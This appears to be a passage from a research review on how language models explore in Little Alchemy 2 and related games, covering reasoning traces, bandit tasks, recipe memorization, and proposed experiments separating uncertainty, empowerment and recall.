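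In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues found this kind of problem in a different task. They gave models phrases to complete, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to work out that the performer is John Lennon, and then recall that his spouse is Yoko Ono. The early layers usually did the first step and the later layers the second. When a model knew both facts separately but still answered wrongly, it had generally finished the first step later. The researchers suggest that by then the computation may have passed the layers that hold the second fact.

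Judging a combination in Little Alchemy 2 requires the same kind of two-step reasoning, so a model could know that life and clay make human, and know what human can be used to make, but still fail to connect the two facts before it chooses.

Pan and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract. They write that the underlying cause of thinking too fast "remains unclear and requires further investigation".

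### An experiment that would test early commitment

A direct test would find the layer after which the model's choice no longer depends on further access to its options. Tokens draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which researchers can block in chosen layers, as Biran and colleagues did to trace how the first fact reached the end of the phrase. In Little Alchemy 2, researchers could block attention from the model's answering point to the inventory and the history in every layer after the tenth, for example. Whether the model still chose the same element would show whether its choice was fixed by layer 10. Repeating the test with different cut-offs across all 80 layers would show where the choice becomes fixed. The second element would need a separate test because the model picks it after writing the first.

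Even if models did fix their choice early, this would not prove that they played poorly because information about empowerment arrived late. Researchers could test that with back-patching, another method from Biran and colleagues. They recorded a model's activity in a later layer, inserted it into an earlier layer and let the model continue from there. In Llama 3 70B, this could correct about 57% of the wrong answers. The test for a correction was lenient, because an answer counted as corrected if any of the 3,160 possible pairs of the model's 80 layers worked.

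The researchers would take each element's activity from layer 72 during the game and insert it into an early layer. If the model normally represents empowerment too late to affect its choice, it should now choose productive elements more often. The researchers would need to select the pair of layers using some games and test it on others, to avoid again reporting the best of thousands of attempts.

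Even if back-patching succeeded, timing might not be the reason. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that back-patching works because it strengthens the model's recall of the relevant facts, whether or not they would otherwise have come too late. Researchers could test this by strengthening the same information without moving it. If timing is the problem, only the early insertion should help. Pan and colleagues tried something close to this control when they strengthened one unit in layer 72, and it did not improve play. Nobody has reported trying the early insertion in this game.

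## What do reasoning models do differently?

DeepSeek-R1 writes far more before each move than GPT-4o does, and in much of that text it alternates between considering possible pairs and reviewing past trials. Pan and colleagues believe this deeper reasoning is why it plays better. Their evidence is consistent with the model checking its record and making reasonable guesses about which pairs will work. There is much less evidence that it considers what a discovery could lead to.

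### Sorting the written reasoning

Pan and colleagues compared the two models' reasoning over the first 150 trials. To get any from GPT-4o, they told it to think step by step. They split the text into sentences and had a third model, GPT-4.1, give each sentence one of seven labels:

- stating a goal or general strategy
- checking the current inventory
- reviewing past trials
- reasoning about an element's properties
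- analysing a possible combination
- predicting what a combination would make
- making the final choice

They merged neighbouring sentences with the same label into a single step. Then they counted the steps and tokens in each trial and worked out how often each label followed each of the others.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was much longer and regularly included all seven kinds of step, while GPT-4o's was short and included fewer. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned most about predicting results, analysing combinations and reviewing past trials. It tended to go back and forth between analysing a combination and reviewing past trials, whereas GPT-4o moved quickly to a final choice.

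The last finding partly reflects the difference in length. If a model writes four steps, there are three transitions, and one of them has to lead to the final choice. With 40 steps, only one transition in 39 has to. Short reasoning will therefore look like a rush to a decision, regardless of its content.

The cycles could also come partly from the labelling. A sentence like "I haven't tried city with water yet" fits two labels, analysing a combination and reviewing past trials. If GPT-4.1 sometimes chose one and sometimes the other, a single long comparison would look like a series of cycles. Pan and colleagues don't report checking GPT-4.1's labels against a person's.

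A bigger limitation is that no label covers what a new element could be used for later. If a model wrote that "human" would combine with almost everything, GPT-4.1 would have to label this as an element's properties or a predicted result, along with sentences that only concern the next trial. So we cannot tell from the label counts whether a player is looking ahead or only wants the next combination to work. The researchers could fix this by adding an eighth label and sorting the same text again.

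Pan and colleagues also describe DeepSeek-R1's strategy as more "human-like" because of its long, repetitive reasoning. But nobody recorded what the human players were thinking, so the model's reasoning can't be compared with theirs.

Finally, a model's written reasoning may not determine its choice. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this in a different task, where an agent had to act correctly as its situation changed, and found that the agent's actions followed its written reasoning. In Little Alchemy 2, researchers could test this by editing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning just before the final choice. For example, they could change a note saying that a pair was untried to say that it had failed. If the model still chose that pair, the note would not have been its reason.

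### What DeepSeek-R1 wrote on trial 200

Pan and colleagues published DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning for one move. By trial 200 of that game, the model had found 48 elements. It went through its inventory and checked possible combinations against pairs that had already failed. It listed earlier successes, such as making a village from a house and a field, and dropped combinations that needed elements it didn't have, such as ash and fruit. After considering pairs involving larger things, including "continent", it found that it had both city and water but had never combined them. It suggested that they might make a port or a harbour, and chose that pair.

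Pan and colleagues treat continent as one of the more empowering elements and note that DeepSeek-R1 considered it but did not choose it. The model's stated reasons for choosing city and water were that the pair was new and might produce something. A player who kept track of past attempts and cared only about the next success would give the same reasons. The model may have seen more potential in continent but failed to think of a partner likely to work with it. Even so, this move does not show the model choosing a pair for what the result could lead to.

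Forty-eight elements allow 1,176 pairs, and the model had made only 199 earlier trials, so its record could rule out at most 17% of the pairs. Checking the record is more useful than this figure suggests, because the pairs that seem most promising to a model are the ones it is most likely to have tried already. But almost a thousand pairs remain after the check, and the model has to choose among them by judging which elements are likely to combine.

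The researchers also found that most of the model's reasoning had little visible connection to its final choice. Only the last sentence helped to explain that choice, and they suggest that some of the reasoning was redundant. If so, the token counts overstate how much useful thinking the model did.

The researchers picked this one move from one game as an illustration. We can't infer from it how often DeepSeek-R1 considers an element's future uses or acts on them.

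### Asking GPT-4o to reason more

If longer reasoning is what helps, prompting GPT-4o to reason longer might improve its exploration. Pan and colleagues tried this at temperature 1, with prompts that combined step-by-step thinking, self-reflection and an explicit hint about strategy. In the prompts, they reminded the model that using a wider variety of elements can open up new possibilities, and told it to check its past attempts and avoid repeating them.

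GPT-4o averaged 43 elements with this help, not significantly more than with its usual prompt (|t| = 1.17, p = 0.304). It kept repeating pairs despite the instruction to check its record.

The test was too small to show that the prompts had no effect. Its p-value is consistent with about four degrees of freedom, which suggests only five games with the new prompt. In a test this small, a difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant, and this one was 1.17 times. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a loss 1.4 times the size of the observed gain to a gain 3.4 times its size.

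Pan and colleagues don't report GPT-4o's average at temperature 1 with the usual prompt. An average of 37 elements would fit its overall average and the general effect of temperature. If that figure is right, the observed gain was six elements, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of about eight to a gain of about 20. A gain of 20 would be a large improvement over 37, and this test could easily have missed it.

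Even at the top of that range, GPT-4o would find about 57 elements, well short of the 85 that DeepSeek-R1 found, so the prompts did not bring the standard model up to the level of the reasoning model.

The experiment didn't test whether reasoning as long as DeepSeek-R1's would help GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's reasoning stayed short even when the researchers asked for more. There is also only one average for the combined changes, so we can't tell whether one helped while another did harm.

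### The best player's reasoning is hidden

OpenAI does not reveal o1's full reasoning, so the analysis covers only DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 found only about half as many elements as o1, so its reasoning may not be representative of o1's. We don't know whether o1's advantage comes from longer reasoning, better reasoning at the same length, or more knowledge of which elements combine.

Pan and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1's performance near human level, but they also report that it significantly outperformed people (t = 3.40, p < 0.027). In their abstract, they name o1 as the only model that did not do worse than people. The p-value is again consistent with a sample of five games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50 to 120 elements for DeepSeek-R1's average. The lower end is not far above people's 42, and people had far fewer trials. It is safer to say that DeepSeek-R1 clearly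 beat the standard models than that it beat people.

### Switching the thinking on and off

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 come from different companies and differ in much more than how long they reason. A better comparison would give one model the same task with more and less reasoning. Nobody seems to have done this with Little Alchemy 2, but researchers have done it with simpler tasks.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used two bandit tasks that people had already played. One had two arms with fixed average payouts and lasted ten rounds. The other had four arms whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking switched off and on, and o3-mini with low and high thinking. They then fitted a model in which

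probability of choosing an arm ∝ exp(β × [Q + φS + ρR])

Q is the reward the player should expect from the arm, S is the uncertainty about that reward, and R is 1 if the player chose the same arm last time and 0 otherwise. A higher β makes choices less random. A higher φ means a stronger preference for uncertain arms, so φ corresponds to the uncertainty weight in Little Alchemy 2. If φ is 1, ten extra points of uncertainty add as much to an arm's appeal as ten extra points of expected reward.

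More thinking made both models' choices less random and increased their preference for uncertain arms. In the two-armed task, o3-mini preferred uncertain arms even more than people did. In the four-armed task, thinking also increased this preference and brought the models' total rewards closer to people's, but neither model explored uncertain arms effectively.

These results count against the idea that standard models fail because they give uncertainty too much weight. Thinking made models pursue uncertainty more in these bandit tasks, and they did better. If thinking has the same effect in Little Alchemy 2, a reasoning model like o1 should have a high uncertainty weight there, and it does. We can't tell from bandits whether thinking also increases the weight on empowerment.

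Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperature of the standard models and found no significant change in the fitted values, whereas temperature had a large effect on the uncertainty weight in Little Alchemy 2. This may be because models repeat failed pairs at low temperatures in Little Alchemy 2, while choosing the same arm again in a bandit task is often sensible.

In one of the study's analyses, o3-mini appeared strongly drawn to uncertainty. But under a second model, which estimates how quickly a player's exploration declines, it explored too little and settled too early on arms that had started well. This conflict is a reason for caution about fitted strategies in general.

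### Better use of evidence, or better choices of what to try?

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates two skills that most exploration tasks combine. A player sees four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show red half the time. The player samples the buttons for two to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then says which one is biased. Sampling earns no reward, so it is useful only as evidence.

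An ideal player is right 67.8% of the time. Suppose a model is right 45% of the time, and a perfect reasoner who saw only that model's samples would be right 60% of the time. The model has then lost 7.8 percentage points by sampling badly and another 15 by drawing the wrong conclusion from its samples. (Only the 67.8% is a real figure.)

For eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, extra reasoning cut the loss from bad conclusions by 10.9 points on average, but the loss from bad sampling by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but all of them sampled worse, although the difference was not significant in one case.

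The amount of text does not easily explain this pattern. At high effort, one model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for the sampling rounds and only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final decision, yet the sampling benefited less. If the pattern holds in other tasks, writing more before each move will mainly help a model use what it already knows, and will help it only a little in deciding what to find out.

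Harris and Slivkins reached a related result by testing exploitation and exploration separately. To test exploitation, they gave each model a history of choices and rewards and asked for the best option. With five buttons, the reasoning model GPT-5 mini was right every time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse, especially when the history was long or the two best options were close. In harder puzzles, where the best button depended on numbers shown on a screen, GPT-5 models generally beat GPT-4 models of similar size, but a simple linear regression did better than either.

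GPT-4 overtook the reasoning model GPT-5.2 on one of these harder puzzles when the researchers let it run Python code. This suggests that standard models sometimes struggle with a long record because they lack a way to process it, which a tool can provide. However, on a puzzle described in words, GPT-4o did worst when it had the code interpreter.

To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked models to suggest a short list from a very large set of options, then ran an ordinary bandit algorithm on the list. In one task with 1,682 films, ten films suggested by Mistral 7B, a small standard model, led to a score of 735, compared with 570 for ten random films. Standard models were also good at suggesting titles for research papers from their abstracts.

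The paper concludes that reasoning models are most promising for exploitation, but its main exploration tests used only standard models, so they don't show whether reasoning helps exploration.

### Does reasoning change which goals a model pursues?

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to Little Alchemy 2. On each trial, the player picks one of six potions as a goal and tries to brew it by choosing two or four ingredients in the right order. Some recipes help with others. After 144 trials of free choice, the player takes a surprise test on every potion. The recipes are arbitrary, so a model can't have learned them in training.

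People tended to go through the potions and then rehearse them. Most models kept repeating potions, and several favoured the easier ones. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) got more trials right than people during the free choice but did worse on the test, because they had mostly brewed potions they already knew.

Molinaro and colleagues then asked GPT-5, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro to think step by step. All three got more trials right than people during the free choice, and their accuracy dropped somewhat less at the test than before. But GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B chose much the same goals as before. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly changed its choices, repeating potions less and rotating through them more, perhaps because it solved them sooner and had time left to practise.

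For two of the three models, reasoning improved how well they reached their goals much more than it changed which goals they set. Choosing a goal for what it will make possible later is closer to empowerment than getting the current recipe right is. However, the instructions gave the models no reason to expect a test, so repeating a known potion was not necessarily a mistake.

### Which explanation fits the reasoning models' lead?

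Pan and colleagues' results are consistent with at least five explanations. Reasoning models may estimate future value better, keep better track of which pairs have failed, recall the game's recipes better, benefit from more computation on each move, or be built on stronger base models.

The explanation with the most direct evidence for DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o is that it kept better track of past trials. It repeated fewer pairs, and its reasoning often referred back to earlier results. Repeated trials could account for much of the gap. If half of GPT-4o's 500 trials were repeats, for example, its 35 elements would have come from 250 new pairs, a success rate of 14%. That is not far below DeepSeek-R1's rate, since 17% of its trials added an element. DeepSeek-R1's rate would still be more impressive, because it had a larger inventory, which makes success harder.

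But a perfect record of the pairs already tried is not enough to play well. Brändle and colleagues' random player never repeated a pair, and it still did worse than people. Nor can record-keeping explain o1's lead over DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek-R1's main weakness was that too many of its new pairs failed. o1 must be better at choosing pairs that work, through either better judgment or better recall.

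More computation per move is compatible with these explanations, because a model has to use the computation for something. For example, a short answer leaves little room to check a new idea against hundreds of past trials. *Computation, Not Memory* supports this reading. The agent's errors fell far more when it reasoned afresh at each step than when it kept its earlier reasoning, because old notes went out of date when the situation changed. The studies that varied thinking within a single model also show that thinking can improve play without changing the underlying model.

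Those studies don't rule out that the underlying model also affects performance in Little Alchemy 2. Pan and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-V3, the standard counterpart of DeepSeek-R1, so they have no comparison that changes only the reasoning. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) gives some reason to think that the underlying model matters, because weak models in that study failed to develop a good strategy even when they used many reasoning tokens.

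The idea that reasoning models estimate future value better has the least support. The main evidence is o1's high empowerment weight, but skill at finding pairs of items that combine would also produce a high weight. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning provides no further evidence. Reasoning models may still look ahead, but the study had no measure that would isolate this.

Later reasoning models still have these problems. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview in long tasks where the model had to work out the rules. In 38 of them, the model settled too early on a poor strategy without testing alternatives properly. In 27, it failed to use relevant information from earlier in the run, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions after being told they were invalid. Because the sample included only failed runs, it doesn't show how often these problems occur overall,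 but it does show that a model can reason at length and still explore too little.

Two experiments would separate the explanations in Little Alchemy 2. In the first, the game would reject any pair that GPT-4o had already tried, without using up a trial. If GPT-4o then found about 85 elements, record-keeping would be enough to explain DeepSeek-R1's lead. In the second, one model would play with its thinking on and off, again with repeated pairs rejected. Any remaining advantage from thinking must come from choosing better new pairs. A regression that included each pair's chance of success could then test whether the model was also choosing pairs for what they led to.

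## How much of the result depends on knowing the words and the recipes?

A player might know that life and clay combine because it has read the recipe, because it knows stories in which a god shapes people from clay, or because it has tried the pair. Pan and colleagues' results don't show how much o1 relied on each of these. Recall makes the results hardest to interpret, because a model that has memorized recipes could find many elements, and appear to seek empowerment, while exploring very little.

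### How recall could look like foresight

Suppose a model has memorized a random fifth of the game's recipes. On each trial, it picks at random from the memorized recipes that use ingredients it has and would make something new. It doesn't plan beyond that trial.

Whatever share of the recipes the model has memorized, it will usually include many more that use "human" than "alien", so the model will use "human" more often. Pan and colleagues' regression would therefore probably give this model a high empowerment weight.

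Researchers could measure this effect with Brändle and colleagues' oracle, a simulated player that has every recipe and considers only the next discovery. Running the regression on the oracle's choices would show how large a weight complete knowledge can produce without foresight. Repeating this with most of the recipes removed would show the same for partial knowledge.

The regression has no term for recall, and the models played the game with its ordinary names. The cross-validation behind the empowerment scores doesn't control for recall either, because it doesn't change what the language model was trained on.

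o1 clearly did not play from a complete memory of the recipes, since a player who did would have about 500 elements after 500 trials, and o1 averaged 177. But partial recall could explain much of its lead over DeepSeek-R1. If o1 were otherwise no better, it would need to recall a working recipe on about 22% of its trials to get from DeepSeek-R1's success rate of 17% to its own 35% (0.22 + 0.78 × 0.17 ≈ 0.35). The real figure would have to be somewhat higher, because o1's larger inventory makes a successful guess less likely. Better guessing could explain the same lead without any recall.

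One way to test whether a model remembers the game's recipes is to ask about them outside the game. Most people could guess that water and fire make steam, but few would guess that fire and mist make air. A model that can name the results of many recipes like the second has very probably read them.

### What the words did for GPT-3.5

An older experiment shows how much the names can matter. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, each playing alone, in a text version of Little Alchemy 2. In the first tasks, which were short, the model had to make a named target. The easiest tasks gave it six attempts and an inventory containing the two ingredients for the target and three unrelated items. The researchers then replaced every name with a random five-character string and ran the tasks again.

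The researchers also gave the models pairs of items that can be combined and asked what each pair would make. They scored each answer by comparing its word vector with that of the correct result, so a close guess such as "lake" for "pond" would earn partial credit.

| Player | Targets made, real names | Targets made, random strings | Similarity of predicted result to real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 50% | 0.67 |
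| Llama 2 | 54% | 23% | 0.59 |
| Random choice | about half | about half | 0.51 |

Five items form ten pairs of different items. A player who picks pairs at random, sometimes repeating one, finds the right pair within six attempts about 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). Without meaningful names, GPT-3.5 therefore did about as well as chance. Llama 2 did worse than chance, probably because it repeated pairs about four times per task on average.

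The drop from 90% to 50% shows that GPT-3.5 relied on the names. But replacing the names with random strings kept the model from using any recipes it remembered as well as the meanings of the words, so the drop doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the models had memorized the game.

The prediction scores give a rough upper limit on how much GPT-3.5 had memorized. A remembered result would score 1. If GPT-3.5's wrong answers were on average no worse than random items, at most about a third of its answers can have been exactly right (0.51 + 0.33 × 0.49 ≈ 0.67), and some of those would have been good guesses. GPT-3.5 therefore could not recall anything close to the full list of recipes when asked, although this is weak evidence about newer and larger models.

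GPT-3.5's advantage over the other players grew when the researchers added more unrelated items, but its success fell sharply when it had to make an intermediate element before the target. Those tasks require the model to work out what it could do with an element it doesn't have yet, which is much closer to judging empowerment than picking a single pair is.

The researchers also let the models play for 200 trials with no target and the usual four starting elements. Whenever a model repeated a pair, they asked it to choose again, up to a limit. Llama 2 still averaged only six elements. GPT-3.5 repeated itself much less than Llama 2 but found about as many elements as random choice did, so avoiding repeats was not enough for it to play well.

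The same knowledge helped a lot with a target and little without one, possibly because naming the target helps the model recall the recipe. Guides to the game usually explain how to make a particular element, such as human. In open play, the prompt doesn't name an element to make, so a model could have read a recipe and still fail to recall it. A poor score in open play is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the recipes.

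The best player in these open games was a simulated player that always made the most empowering element it could. The paper describes this kind of player as performing on par with people, but it beat them in Brändle and colleagues' study, so GPT-3.5's loss to it does not show that GPT-3.5 played worse than a person would have.

The paper also studied groups of six models. Groups whose members switched partners outperformed groups in which every member shared with all the others, though for GPT-3.5 this held only when discoveries passed automatically between neighbours.

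### Recipes that no model has read

*Connect the Dots* removes both sources of help with a game called Alchemy-Random, in which each environment has its own elements, with names such as lqlrr and gwzzz, and its own randomly generated recipes. The prompt tells the model not to guess recipes from the names. It also gives each element's tier, and every recipe makes something of a higher tier than its ingredients.

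The model has to make a target element within 8 rounds in the easier version or 15 in the harder one. It then gets more targets in the same environment, with the same recipes, and writes notes for itself between targets.

In one environment with four starting elements, the route to a target called fhsj was:

- lqlrr and gwzzz make hjklt
- lqlrr and vbpzh make nlji
- hjklt and nlji make joouk
- joouk and joouk make fhsj

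A model with these recipes in its notes needs four rounds to make fhsj. A model without them has to find two particular pairs among the ten that the starting elements allow. If the limit is eight rounds, it can spend at most six on this search, because the last two steps take a round each. A player trying the ten pairs in an arbitrary order finds both within six attempts a third of the time (15 of the 45 possible positions for the two pairs). Its chance of making fhsj is lower, since it may also fail on the later steps. Success on later targets therefore depends heavily on recording the results of earlier attempts.

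The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on Alchemy-Random with the model's thinking switched off. When they trained it by reinforcement learning on a different game, in which it had to work out what four unlabelled controls did, its rewards rose in Alchemy-Random as well. When they trained it on both games, its rewards in Alchemy-Random rose quickly and then fluctuated. These results suggest that training can improve how a model records and reuses discoveries even when names are meaningless. The experiments with larger models used other tasks, so they don't show how a leading model would do in Alchemy-Random.

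The rewards also don't directly measure either exploration strategy. When there is a target, an element is worth making only if at least one of its uses leads to the target, whether it has one use or 83, so a player could sensibly ignore empowerment. The tiers also reveal part of what leads to what, which a player of Little Alchemy 2 has to work out.

### How current models do in GemForge

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested leading models and people on 20 new text games with hidden rules. In one game, GemForge, the player combines raw materials into gems and combines those gems into more valuable ones. Five recipes make the lowest tier of gems, four make the middle tier and two make the highest. The names are ordinary words such as jade and opal, but the researchers invented the recipes, so knowing about real gems is little help.

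A failed combination sets the player back more here than in Little Alchemy 2, because it destroys both ingredients and leaves nearly worthless slag. The player's score depends on what they hold at the end of the round. They play five rounds, all with the same recipes.

The table gives each model's best score per run, averaged over three runs, as a percentage of the highest possible score. The standard deviation shows how much the three runs differed. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are programs that run a model, pass it the game's output and let it use tools, for example to write code.

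| Player | Program | Best score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | none | 99.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 93.9% | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenCode | 72.6% | 45.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 63.8% | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 61.8% | 36.4 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 53.0% | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 50.1% | 8.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 38.0% | 10.3 |
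| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 32.1% | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 24.7% | 18.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenCode | 20.2% | 22.0 |

These models do not seem to have memorized the recipes in advance. Claude Opus 5 reached 93.9% in Claude Code, but it averaged only 39.4% over all five rounds and typically needed three or four rounds to reach its best score. A model that had memorized the recipes could have scored close to 100% in the first round.

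The same model scored almost three times as high in Claude Code as in OpenCode, so the program running a model can matter more than which model it is. Many of the other differences could be due to chance. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 35 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but Gemini's three runs varied so much that this gap is only 1.3 times its standard error.

The table's comparison favours people because it sets the best of 21 to 30 students against the average of a model's three runs. Li and colleagues give an average for all participants only across the 20 games together. That average was 43.6%, compared with 84.3% for the best person in each game. Ten of the 11 models they ran in OpenCode beat 43.6%, so typical current models outscored the typical student on these games, though the best students still did better than any model.

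Some of the low scores in GemForge came from the model giving up on exploration too early. In one run, Claude Opus 5 failed to combine two high-tier gems, concluded that such gems never combine, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 of the possible 791 points. In another, it used a method called EvoTest, which rewrites the model's instructions between rounds. After jade and opal produced slag, the new instructions banned all combinations of middle-tier and high-tier gems, including ones the model had never tried. The model's score stayed at 83 points or below.

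One failure was poor evidence for that ban. If the four middle-tier recipes make four different gems, there are six pairs of different gems, and at most two of those pairs work, so a first attempt chosen at random would fail at least two times in three. A player who gave weight to uncertainty would have gone on to try the other pairs, although the penalty for failing gives some reason for caution that is absent in Little Alchemy 2.

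Li and colleagues suggest that people did better because they explored more broadly. In the ten games that stayed the same from round to round, the actions people took in consecutive rounds had a similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for models. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next round 33% of the time (13 of 39 cases), compared with 22% for models (52 of 238).

The difference in recovery is weak evidence because it is only about 1.4 times its standard error, even if we treat every case as independent, which the researchers warn against. They also compared the three highest-scoring people in each game with ordinary runs of one model, Claude Opus 5. People selected for a high best score will tend to have set more new records, whatever their strategy.

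GemForge scores reflect how well a player finds recipes and manages scarce ingredients, so we can't use them to estimate how much weight a player gives to uncertainty or empowerment. Making a gem that leads to a better gem earns more points, so a player would do it even if it didn't value empowerment. The scores do show that some leading models still explore poorly when they can't rely on recipes they already know.

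### Exploring TextCraft without a task

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to open play by giving models no task and asking them to explore an environment freely for up to 100 steps. One of the three environments was TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft's recipes, in which players gather materials and craft items. The others involved household objects and simple science experiments.

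The researchers listed facts about each environment that a good explorer should discover, such as important objects and what the player can do with them. They then measured coverage:

coverage = facts discovered / facts on the list

An agent that discovers 7 of 20 listed facts has a coverage of 35%. Another test checked whether the exploration was useful. The exploring model passed what it had learned to another model, Qwen3-4B, which then attempted tasks in the same environment. Because the same model attempted every set of tasks, any difference in success came from the exploration and not from skill at the tasks.

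The tests included three small open models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ye and colleagues found that training models to complete tasks did not reliably teach them to explore across the three environments. Models trained this way often stopped early, saw only a small part of the environment or kept returning to the same few things. Training that also rewarded models for covering more of the environment improved exploration and later success at tasks.

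This finding doesn't transfer easily to Little Alchemy 2. Reasoning models such as o1 learn largely from rewards for solving problems, yet o1 explored the game far better than the standard models. This may be because the task in Little Alchemy 2 is to find new elements, so training a model to pursue its task would also lead it to explore.

Coverage also isn't enough to identify a player's strategy. The nearest equivalent in Little Alchemy 2 is the share of the 720 elements that a player finds, which was about 25% for o1 and 6% for people. A player could reach high coverage by trying little-used elements, choosing productive ones or knowing the recipes. Players could know the recipes in TextCraft too, because Minecraft's recipes are as easy to find online as those of Little Alchemy 2.

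### An experiment with and without meaningful names

Alchemy-Random, GemForge and TextCraft show how well models explore, but not whether uncertainty or empowerment describes their choices. To find out, researchers would need to fit Pan and colleagues' regression to a current model while changing what the model can know beforehand. Changing only the names would separate prior knowledge from what the model learns during play. A further version of the game, with sensible recipes that the model has never seen, would separate remembering recipes from understanding the words.

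| Version of the game | Remembered recipes can help | Meanings of the names can help |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipes and names | yes | yes |
| New recipes, meaningful names | no | yes |
| Original recipes, meaningless names | no | no |

If the empowerment weight falls sharply when the recipes are new, much of it probably came from remembered recipes. If it persists with new recipes but disappears when the names are meaningless, the model was judging elements by what their names mean. People seem to do this, since their preference for empowerment disappeared in Tiny Pixels, where the names and pictures meant nothing.

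The weight might also persist without meaningful names. The model would then have to be learning which elements are productive as it plays. Its weight should start near zero and rise, so the researchers should fit the early and late trials separately. This would be the most interesting result, because neither recall nor the meanings of words could explain it. The model might still be returning to elements that had worked before, so the regression would need to include each element's record of success.

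For the versions with meaningful names, the researchers would also need to measure how likely each pair is to work, to separate empowerment from good guesses about the next trial. If the version with meaningless names kept the original recipes, they could use the same true empowerment counts with either set of names, so a change in the weight could not come from a change in those counts.

The new recipes would have to be as easy to guess as the old ones. Otherwise the weight on empowerment could fall because the new game made less sense, even if the model had never remembered a recipe. Researchers could check this by testing people who had never seen either game. If they showed the same preference for empowerment in both, the recipes would be a fair match.

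The choice of meaningless names also matters. A model may find random strings harder to copy and keep track of than ordinary words, and the resulting mistakes could look like a change of strategy. Invented words that are easy to read would reduce this problem, and the researchers could check whether repeated pairs and invalid moves became more common. They would also have to block web access and run every version in the same program, because the program had a large effect on scores in GemForge.

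Five games per version would not be enough. The standard error of o1's average was about 14 elements, which implies a standard deviation of about 31 between games. With that much variation, researchers would need roughly 38 games per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 elements. Detecting a change in the empowerment weight could take more or fewer games, depending on how much that weight varies from game to game.
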